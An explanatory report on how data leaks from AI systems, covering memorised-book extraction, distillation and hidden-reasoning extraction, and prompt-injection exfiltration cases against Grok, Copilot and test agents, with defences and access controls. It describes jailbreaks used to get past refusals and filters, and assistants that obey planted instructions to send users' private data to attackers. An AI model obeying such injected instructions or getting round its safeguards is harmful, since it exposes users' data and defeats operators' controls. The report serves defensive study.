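A clinic can check who is asking before its AI assistant opens a patient's record, but it can't restrict access to information the model memorised in training this way, because every customer's requests go to the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have extracted whole books from commercial models, and AI companies report that competitors have copied their models' skills through millions of ordinary-looking requests. There is much less evidence on the extraction of personal data, such as phone numbers.

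### How models memorise text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. After each prediction, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Later adjustments for other text may largely undo the effect of a sentence that appears once, but if the sentence appears thousands of times, the adjustments add up until the model can continue it word for word. Larger models can store more of these details. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which memorisation rose consistently with both model size and repetition.

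Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, far too many to get right by luck in most kinds of text.

Short facts are harder to interpret. Suppose a tester gives a model a woman's name and employer and asks for her work email address. The model answers with her first name, a dot, her surname and the company's domain. The address may be correct, but the model could have guessed it from the prompt. Such hints can make models appear to memorise more than they do, and *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a way to measure memorisation that controls for them. A correct phone number is stronger evidence of memorisation because nothing in a person's name suggests the digits.

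In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract hundreds of verbatim passages from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. Two years later, another team used a simple repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT output training data, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters.

### Extracting books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of commercial models. In August and September 2025, the team tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily, so the results don't show how well the commercial models have memorised a typical book.

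The team gave each model a few opening words from a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the real text, the team kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used Best-of-N, a jailbreak that tries many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. As a control, the team tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none could reproduce its text.

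Models rarely reproduce a whole book without mistakes, so the team used a measure called near-verbatim recall, which allows small errors but excludes coincidental matches. It is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces, in order, in long, nearly exact passages. Software finds matching stretches of text, joins those separated by only a few differing words, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words.

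Take an invented book of 1,000 words. The model reproduces 90 words exactly, gets two wrong and reproduces the next 60. The software joins these stretches into one passage with 150 matching words. Much later, the model reproduces another 80 words exactly, but that passage is too short to count. The result is:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{150}{1{,}000} = 15\%$$

The model actually reproduced 230 words of the book, or 23%, so the measure is conservative.

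For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

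Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and all four models failed the first step for *The Duchess War*. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, so they warn against ranking the models by these results.

The safeguards failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trained refusals stopped the plain request but not the jailbreak. Even after the jailbreak, it refused some requests for longer passages until the team changed an ordinary API setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't refuse, but an output filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty answer. The team avoided this by changing the settings and the wording of the request. No safeguard stopped Grok 3 from reciting *Harry Potter*, although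 it refused to continue *1984* at the 24th request.

GPT-4.1's refusals held up best. Getting past them took thousands of jailbreak attempts, and even then the model stopped at the end of the first chapter. But it sometimes answered a request it had refused earlier, and the team extracted more text by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. The 4.0% therefore shows how much one method recovered, not how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised.

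The team told the companies about its results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones.

This result matters more as a test of safeguards than as a way to pirate novels, since an imperfect copy cost $120. The companies had strong legal reasons to stop their models from reciting copyrighted books, yet three of the four models still recited most of one.

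### Training can hide memorised text without removing it

In a follow-up study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got models to recite books without using a jailbreak or any text from the books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (trained them further on examples they supplied) on a task resembling one a company might use to build a writing assistant. They then gave the models plot summaries of 81 copyrighted books that they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

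Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the models reproduced some exact passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well in a test on one book, while machine-generated stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real authors reactivates text that the models had already memorised.

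The study reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this figure counts any match of at least five words and combines 100 attempts at each excerpt, so it is not comparable with near-verbatim recall. When the team fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, average coverage was about 49%, but only 5.6% of that, or roughly 3% of a book, came from passages longer than 50 words. A few books were far above this average. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in passages that long.

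An experiment with the open model Llama 3.1 405B shows more directly how safety training affects memorised text. The version Meta released before training the model to follow instructions readily reproduced the test books, while the version released afterwards hardly did. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the later version, most of the memorised text came back. A customer who can fine-tune a model may therefore be able to remove the refusals that protect its training data. Output filters can still help, and they lowered some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

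Neither study tested a model released in 2026. Newer models may refuse more reliably or have better filters, but these results are no reason to assume they memorise less.

### Do the book results apply to personal data?

Training data can contain many full copies of a bestselling novel and quotations from it, while a private person's phone number may appear on a single page. Researchers describe this difference with the term *k*-eidetic memorisation. A model has *k*-eidetically memorised a string if someone can extract it and it appears in at most *k* training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that low values of *k* raise more serious privacy concerns, because a name and phone number found in only a few documents are more likely to be private than a common phrase.

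Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a model that recalls 95.8% of *Harry Potter* probably recalls a far smaller share of the phone numbers in its training data. Some people are more exposed than others. If dozens of directory sites copy the same person's listing, their number appears dozens of times in that data.

Much of the recent research on personal data uses open models because researchers can search their training data for the correct answer. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) considers one attacker who knows the text just before the personal detail in the training data, and another who knows little more than the person's name. Testing with the first attacker gives a better idea of what the model has stored, while testing with the second better reflects what a curious stranger could find out. A company that reported only the second result would understate how much personal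 data its model contains.

Closed models are harder to test. Ahmed and colleagues didn't need access to the companies' training data, because a nearly exact passage of 100 words is strong evidence of memorisation by itself. A phone number isn't, so the tester has to know the correct number already and make sure that the model didn't find it through web search. The published evidence is therefore too limited to show how often current commercial models reveal private details.

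Attackers also have trouble telling real details from invented ones. If a model gives phone numbers for 100 people and only one is correct, all the numbers look equally plausible, and the attacker has to check them some other way. That makes bulk collection less useful, but it doesn't protect the person whose number is correct, and calls to the wrong numbers would disturb unrelated people.

Testing only in English could miss some leaks. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reviews research in which models tended to memorise more in languages with less training text than in similar languages with more.

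The risk from fine-tuning is easier to avoid. Liu and colleagues cite two studies in which fine-tuning on text containing personal information had an effect like the one they found with books. A business that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records puts those records into the weights, where its login checks no longer apply. It can usually avoid this by keeping the records in a database and retrieving only what each answer needs, although retrieved documents can leak in other ways.

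### Copying a model by asking it questions

A model's skills can also leak through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can also use it to copy a model without permission. The copy can do many of the same things as the original, although the competitor doesn't get the original's weights.

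In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

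Few of these requests would look suspicious to a filter that reads one exchange at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Even a single account's history may look ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which is modest for a business customer. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's account-level monitoring therefore looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

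Later reports describe larger campaigns. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), one operation by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times the total that Anthropic had reported in February. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

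There is better evidence of how much copying happens than of its effect. A provider can count requests in its logs, but it can't easily show how good a competitor's model would have been without the copying. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. The companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

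Google identified a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and says such attacks don't typically put average users at risk. That seems right for people who use Gemini directly. But ClawBeat also reports that some of the companies copying Claude bought users' transcripts from resellers. Someone who used one of those resellers for cheap access may have had private conversations sold as training data, without any attack on the model's safeguards.

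### Extracting hidden reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary, partly because the full reasoning is valuable to anyone copying the model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI experiments in which models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries.

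OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning, which began by early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting direct access to stored user conversations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but gave no hard evidence.

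OpenAI has since reported that in its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026). Classifiers now check whether the model is leaking reasoning through the text it sends to outside tools. The API also discards hidden reasoning if the caller edits an earlier message, which makes it harder for attackers to exploit their control of the conversation history.

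How much protection a low success rate gives depends on what the attacker wants. If the test figures held in practice, a million attempts would yield about 540,000 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 2,000 from the newer one. That drop would be a serious setback for someone training a competing model, which takes large amounts of data. A 0.2% success rate would be much less reassuring if the target were a person's medical history, since a single success could expose it.

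Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports similar progress, with early evidence suggesting that the company's defences cut the amount of data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that extraction of reasoning tokens is now 10 to 100 times lower, an equivalent reduction. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it detects, so campaigns that learned to avoid detection would make the defences look better than they are.

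These defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At 0.1%, a business that sends a million harmless requests would lose 1,000 answers, and it may still have to pay for the blocked requests. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

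### Which defences work?

The only certain way to stop a model from memorising a document is to leave that document out of the training data. Developers can filter out phone numbers and payment card numbers fairly easily because these have a recognisable form. A private story about someone's illness is much harder to recognise, especially if the text gives enough detail to identify the person without naming them.

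Removing duplicates from training data reduces the repetition that encourages memorisation. This should work well for a web page that hundreds of sites have copied, but software that looks for exact copies will miss a new edition or a long quotation. A model may also still memorise text that appears only once.

For books, developers may do better to examine particular collections. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had extracted and found that 90% of those longer than 150 words were in neither. Yet 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This suggests that the models learned from complete copies, which developers could exclude from training data. Buying the books might resolve a copyright dispute, but a model can memorise a purchased copy just as easily.

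Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps each record's influence and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

$$P(\text{output with the record}) \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{output without the record})$$

A smaller value of the number *ε* (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model trained without your phone number would produce it once in a billion answers. If *ε* is 1, adding one record that contains your phone number can raise this rate to at most about 2.7 in a billion.

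The guarantee weakens quickly if the number appears in several records. With 50 copies, the multiplier becomes *e*⁵⁰, which is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Differential privacy therefore works best after the developer has removed duplicates. The added noise also tends to make a model less capable, so it is easier to justify for fine-tuning on a hospital's records than for training a general-purpose model on the web.

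Blocking verbatim output leaves the memorised text in the model. Google's filter interrupted some attempts to extract books, but Ahmed and colleagues got past it. A filter that looks for exact matches can also miss a passage with a few words changed. To block personal data, the provider would need a list of the private details, which would itself be a target for theft.

Rate limits do little against someone who wants a single phone number. They wouldn't necessarily have stopped the book extraction either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced most of *Harry Potter* in 171 follow-up requests. The 5,179 attempts to jailbreak GPT-4.1 would have been easier to notice. A per-account limit forces an attacker who is distilling the model to open more accounts, so it helps only if the provider can make accounts expensive to create or detect the links between them.

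The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This could work against a company that collects millions of answers without checking them closely. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic faced the same objection when it planned to secretly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers.

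## What can leak from the applications and data connected to a model?

An AI assistant can leak emails, files and chat histories that were never in its model's training data. Operators connect models to this information to make them more useful, and each connection adds data that could leak. In 2026, security companies demonstrated such leaks in Grok and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. These cases concern confidential data, unlike most of the jailbreak tests in earlier sections, but they are demonstrations rather than known thefts.

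### Three conditions for a leak

An outsider can steal data through someone else's AI assistant when three conditions hold together:

- The assistant can read private data.
- It also reads content that an outsider can influence, such as incoming email or a web page.
- It has a way to send information to a place where the outsider can collect it.

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A good assistant may need all three, but together they are dangerous because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's.

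Suppose Maria runs a building firm and uses an assistant that can search her mailbox, read new messages and open web pages. An attacker sends her a fake supplier newsletter with hidden instructions for the assistant to send her bank details to the attacker's server. When Maria asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant reads the newsletter and follows the instructions. It requests a web page from that server and includes the bank details in the request. Maria sees only an accurate summary of her mail.

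If the assistant couldn't search the mailbox, it might still obey the newsletter, but it would have no bank details to send. It could still leak anything private in the other new messages, so it would have to process each message separately to be safe.

If the assistant read only what Maria had written herself, the attacker's instructions would never reach it, but it would be a poor email assistant. As a compromise, it could also read mail from her colleagues, but one of them could forward the newsletter with the instructions in it.

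If the assistant had no way to send anything out, it might still put the bank details in the summary, but only Maria would see them. The ability to send data out is often the least disruptive condition to remove, but it is hard to remove completely. Blocking outgoing email isn't enough if the assistant can still open web pages, or if the app automatically loads images from addresses the assistant writes.

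Removing a condition prevents the theft but not all other harm. The newsletter could still get the assistant to delete messages, or to give Maria a false account number for a supplier.

### Grok's leaked chat histories

*Grok chat history leak* (Adversa AI, 2026) reports an attack that began when a user asked Grok to summarise a web page. Adversa AI, a security company, had put encrypted instructions on the page, and Grok decrypted them with its code-running tool and followed them. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the attack could steal the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history.

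Input filters missed the encrypted instructions because they classify text without running code, so they could not decrypt it. The instructions became readable only after they had passed the filters. Adversa AI argues that Grok also treated them as more trustworthy because they came from its own tool, although an outsider had written them. No later safeguard stopped Grok from sending the data to the attacker's address.

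Adversa AI told Grok's developer, xAI, about the problem in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It published the general method but withheld the working instructions. It recommends checking any tool call whose contents come from a fetched page or decrypted text. Such a check could stop the leak even if no filter recognised the attack.

The company used the same technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini, but only to get content that the model normally refuses to produce. The jailbreak exposed nobody's private data. The technique's success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, though Google had not fully fixed the problem.

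### Three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft sells several products under the Copilot name, and reports sometimes confuse them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a password leak disclosed in August as an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. But Varonis, which found the flaw, says in *CoSnitch* (2026) that it affected Copilot Personal. United Nations University also reports that the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. Two other flaws disclosed in 2026 did affect the business version.

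| Flaw | Product | What could leak | What the victim had to do | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files | Click a link | Rated it critical in June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Data in connected apps, including a password in an email | Click a link | Patched it on 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private work data | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Patched three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |

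In CoSnitch, a link made Copilot run the attacker's request as if the user had typed it, and Copilot sent out the results by fetching a web page. The access permissions worked as designed, because the user had allowed Copilot to read the connected mailbox. Copilot wrongly treated any request to use its connections as coming from the user. The leak would also have been hard to detect through network monitoring, since Copilot routinely fetches web pages.

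The Next Web reports that the links in SearchLeak used a genuine microsoft.com address, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to flag them.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them, even after a password change. When an assistant has such a memory, the three conditions don't have to hold in the same conversation. It might read a malicious page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and act on the planted instructions when it opens the user's mailbox on Friday.

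Microsoft patched CoSnitch about eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that it is unclear how. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the fix removed the underlying weakness or only blocked this attack.

Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) describes attacks that required even less from the victim. They hid instructions in an email, which Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. The user never had to open the email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft documented a block on outbound traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code, but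 the block failed.

The three separate patches show how hard it is to remove every way of sending data out. Copilot still needs to read private files and incoming email, so one overlooked route out is enough to make the attack work again. Researchers disclosed a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in the same product in 2025.

Neither Varonis nor Cato Networks, Simonovich's employer, knows of any real attacks that used CoSnitch or ReLeak. This is only mildly reassuring, because a leak that looks like normal traffic may leave little evidence. Both companies sell AI security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise such flaws, but the flaws were serious enough for Microsoft to patch.

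### A support assistant that kept only its system prompt secret

A user can also extract information directly, without planting instructions for someone else's assistant. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab carried out on a customer's support assistant before launch. The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 all asked the assistant about itself, and all failed. Attempt 131 worked because the testers instead requested the assistant's answers in a raw data format.

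The assistant then disclosed how it divided work among several specialised agents, which tools it used, what it sent to those tools and its safety classifier's verdicts. It also gave the testers internal procedures written for support staff, but it never revealed its system prompt. The classifier's verdicts would be particularly useful to an attacker because, as McKenzie and colleagues explained, they show which attempts are getting closer to success.

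The safeguard that failed was a set of rules in the system prompt. El Yadini explains that these rules applied to the question but not the answer, so they didn't stop the model from answering a harmless question about a claim with a lot of internal data.

Quarkslab demonstrated the problem publicly on a copy of the customer's system, built around a fictional health insurer to protect the customer's identity. The copy is simpler than the real system and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because the testers didn't know which model the customer used. The demonstration shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

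The second and third conditions always hold when the user is the attacker, because the user writes the messages and reads the replies. The company's only two options are then to limit what the assistant can read or to check what it puts in a reply.

El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. That is convincing for tool calls and classifier verdicts, which customers don't need and software can easily recognise. It is less convincing for internal procedures, because a filter that looks for raw data could miss one that the assistant has paraphrased. The company could also keep procedures the assistant doesn't need out of its document collection.

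### Silent Egress: measuring traffic instead of answers

Testers who read only an assistant's answers would miss a leak like the one from Maria's mailbox. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the network requests an AI agent made while it worked. "Egress" is the security term for data leaving a system.

Researchers at eBay built a test agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They put made-up sensitive data, such as an API key, in the model's input, then told the agent to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions to send the data to a server the researchers controlled. Some were in parts of the page that visitors don't normally see, such as the description that software uses for link previews.

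They varied three things:

- The instructions appeared in the page's title, description, body or link text.
- The agent reached the page directly or through a series of redirects.
- The instructions told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

This gave 16 combinations, and the team ran each 30 times, for 480 runs. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the hidden instructions almost certainly caused the contacts in the main experiment.

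The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, its final answer looked harmless, so an output monitor that read only the answers would have missed about 400 of the 423.

Contacting the server doesn't always mean the secret leaked. When the instructions called for the whole secret, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in 232. When they called for four pieces, it contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, and the team detected sensitive data in the first request in only 63.

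Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting a secret helps it get past filters that check one request at a time. This is plausible because four characters of a key can look like ordinary technical data. But their figures for split secrets contain an error: they report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs, but within the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first. Their results for whole secrets are more reliable.

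The team then tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the server | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted web domains | 100% | 0% |
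| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive words | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains gave the clearest result. The agent followed the attacker's instructions and tried to contact the server every time, but software outside the model blocked every attempt. The warnings worked only if the model ignored those instructions, and they failed in more than half the runs.

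The other zeros are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which appeared in the test attack's web address. The last two filters check requests that the model has already written, so they shouldn't change the rate of attempts. Yet that rate fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when it is being monitored, but they don't explain how information about the filter could reach the model. Some other difference between the runs may have caused the drop.

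The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view, the agent had hardly any safety instructions and the model was small. But the attack used simple, explicit instructions, and a skilled attacker might do better. A permitted-domain list would also be less reliable in practice, because an attacker might take over a page on a permitted site or use one that forwards visitors elsewhere.

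Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. OpenAI's test results suggest the opposite, at least for attacks the company already knows about.

### OpenAI's prompt-injection scores

OpenAI tests its models against prompt injections hidden in the results that tools return. One set of attacks comes through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email and file storage. The other comes through web search and function calling, which lets the model use tools a developer has defined. Higher scores mean the model resisted more attacks.

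| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

GPT-5.1 failed against about a third of the connector attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted essentially all of them. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the mid-sized Terra did better than Sol on search and function calling, so size doesn't explain the differences between those models.

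But OpenAI describes these as known attacks. A developer can train a model to resist these and similar attacks, which will raise its score even if it remains vulnerable to others. A real attacker can also rewrite an instruction until it works, which is how Nasr and colleagues got past published defences.

GPT-5.4's results show how much the choice of attacks matters. The model failed against 0.2% of the connector attacks but 30.3% of the search and function-calling attacks, which OpenAI says have largely the same format but are stronger. The tools also differed, so the strength of the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, the connector result alone would have given a very misleading picture of how well the model resists attacks.

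Even a low failure rate can matter when one attack reaches many people. If an attacker emailed 100,000 users of an assistant that failed 0.1% of the time, about 100 of them could have data leaked, provided the other two conditions held. The attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which users were vulnerable.

In August 2026, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find new attacks by repeatedly playing against defending models. These tests measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks better than a fixed set of attacks does. However, GPT-Red controls only one message in each test, while a real attacker might plant instructions in several documents. It may also miss approaches that a human would try.

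These scores don't measure how often data leaks, which also depends on where the application lets the model send it. A model that resists 91% of attacks may leak nothing if its application cannot send data out, while even a model that resists 99.9% may eventually leak a customer's records if nothing outside the model limits where it can send them.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

OWASP gave system prompt leakage its own entry in its 2025 list of risks. But Anthropic, which publishes Claude's system prompts, says that getting the model to reveal one is not a cybersecurity risk.

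The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a leak should do little damage if an operator follows OWASP's advice to keep secrets out of the prompt. OWASP is mainly concerned about operators who put secrets there.

Anthropic's view fits a prompt that only describes how an assistant should behave. An attacker gains little from reading a prompt that tells the assistant to be polite, answer briefly and avoid medical diagnoses. Customers may benefit from seeing what the operator has asked the assistant to do. Trying to hide such a prompt also takes effort that could go into protecting something more valuable. The assistant of Quarkslab's customer never revealed its system prompt but gave away internal procedures.

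OWASP's concern applies when a system prompt contains a secret or acts as a security rule. Suppose the shop's system prompt includes a password for the order database. Anyone who extracts the prompt may be able to use the password without going through the assistant. The shop should move the password to software that the model can't read, and replace it if it may already have leaked.

A leaked rule from the prompt can cause trouble even when it contains no password. If the prompt tells the assistant to approve refunds below £50 without asking for evidence, a customer who reads it may claim £49 for parcels that arrived safely. Hiding the rule would make this less likely, but customers could still discover the limit by trial and error. The shop would be safer if its refund software checked whether each parcel had arrived.

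Some operators also keep their prompts secret for commercial reasons, since a competitor could quickly copy a prompt that may have taken months to refine. This is reasonable, but they shouldn't rely on that secrecy to protect their customers' data.

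## What do access controls stop that filters cannot?

The main argument for access controls is that a jailbroken model can't reveal a record it never had and couldn't fetch. Software outside the model enforces these controls regardless of the model's output. If a doctor and a stranger send the same request for a patient's record, a content filter can't distinguish between them, but the clinic's database can because it checks the login instead of the wording.

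Most of the evidence on these controls concerns confidential data. The exception is identity checks for stronger models, which mainly limit who can get help with hacking.

### Limits of the argument

Access controls protect data only as well as the permissions they enforce. If a clinic lets every receptionist open every file, an instruction injected into a receptionist's AI assistant can make it open any file too. Excessive permissions may do little harm while staff have to know where to look, but an AI search tool can find a forgotten salary spreadsheet in answer to an innocent question. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI systems, warns that search by meaning may surface sensitive information that ordinary applications would have kept hidden.

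Permission checks run when the model fetches data, so they don't protect data that is already in the conversation. Suppose a doctor opens a patient's record in the assistant and then asks it to read a web page that contains malicious instructions to send the record elsewhere. The doctor was allowed to open the record, so the permission check passed. If the assistant follows the page's instructions, only a limit on outgoing data can stop the leak.

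A model generates memorised text from its weights, so there is no document request at which to check a user's permissions. The operator can still restrict who uses the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a fine-tuned model inherit the permissions of its training documents. Only staff allowed to read the personnel files could then use a model fine-tuned on them.

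Access controls also do not stop an attacker who is authorized to see the data. A nurse who plans to sell patients' details passes every check with a genuine login, though logs and limits on bulk requests may expose the theft. People can also work out a secret from documents they are allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says language models make this risk worse. For example, if only one person works on a project, an employee who can see the project's staff list and total pay bill can work out that person's salary.

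### Permissions on retrieval

Company assistants often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Many systems store each passage as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can find similar passages even if the words differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a search does not take into account who is asking, and that several early vector databases had no authentication. The vectors also need protection, because researchers showed in 2023 how to recover most of a passage's text from its vector.

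The permission check is best placed inside the database. With row-level security, the database applies a rule about who may read each row and withholds forbidden rows before the assistant receives any results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, cites a test in which row-level security reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. If the 0.2% also came from 1,000 queries, leaks fell from two to none, which could be chance. A better reason to trust row-level security is that the database applies the same rule to every query.

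Leaks return when software has to guess permissions or when document labels are wrong. The survey describes a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74% of the material it should have when users' questions left out the project's name. Another group of defences remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted the labels on 5% to 10% of documents.

To test these permissions, a tester can log in as one user, search for another user's documents and check which passages the database returns. Reading the assistant's answers isn't enough, because the model may have received a forbidden passage without mentioning it. *AGL-1* recommends logging each query, who made it, which document versions came back, and why the system allowed or denied access.

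A conversation with several people needs a stricter rule. If a manager and a junior colleague share an assistant in a group chat, the assistant shouldn't use a document that only the manager may read.

### Separation between customers

An AI provider runs many customers' conversations on shared equipment and has to keep them apart. It usually does this in the infrastructure beneath the model, for instance by giving each session its own container, a closed-off environment for running software.

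Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found a gap in ChatGPT's use of this separation. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers from different accounts could exchange information through a shared internal service. An attacker could use that channel to plant instructions in someone else's session and take data from it. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that OpenAI has since shut down the internal system involved.

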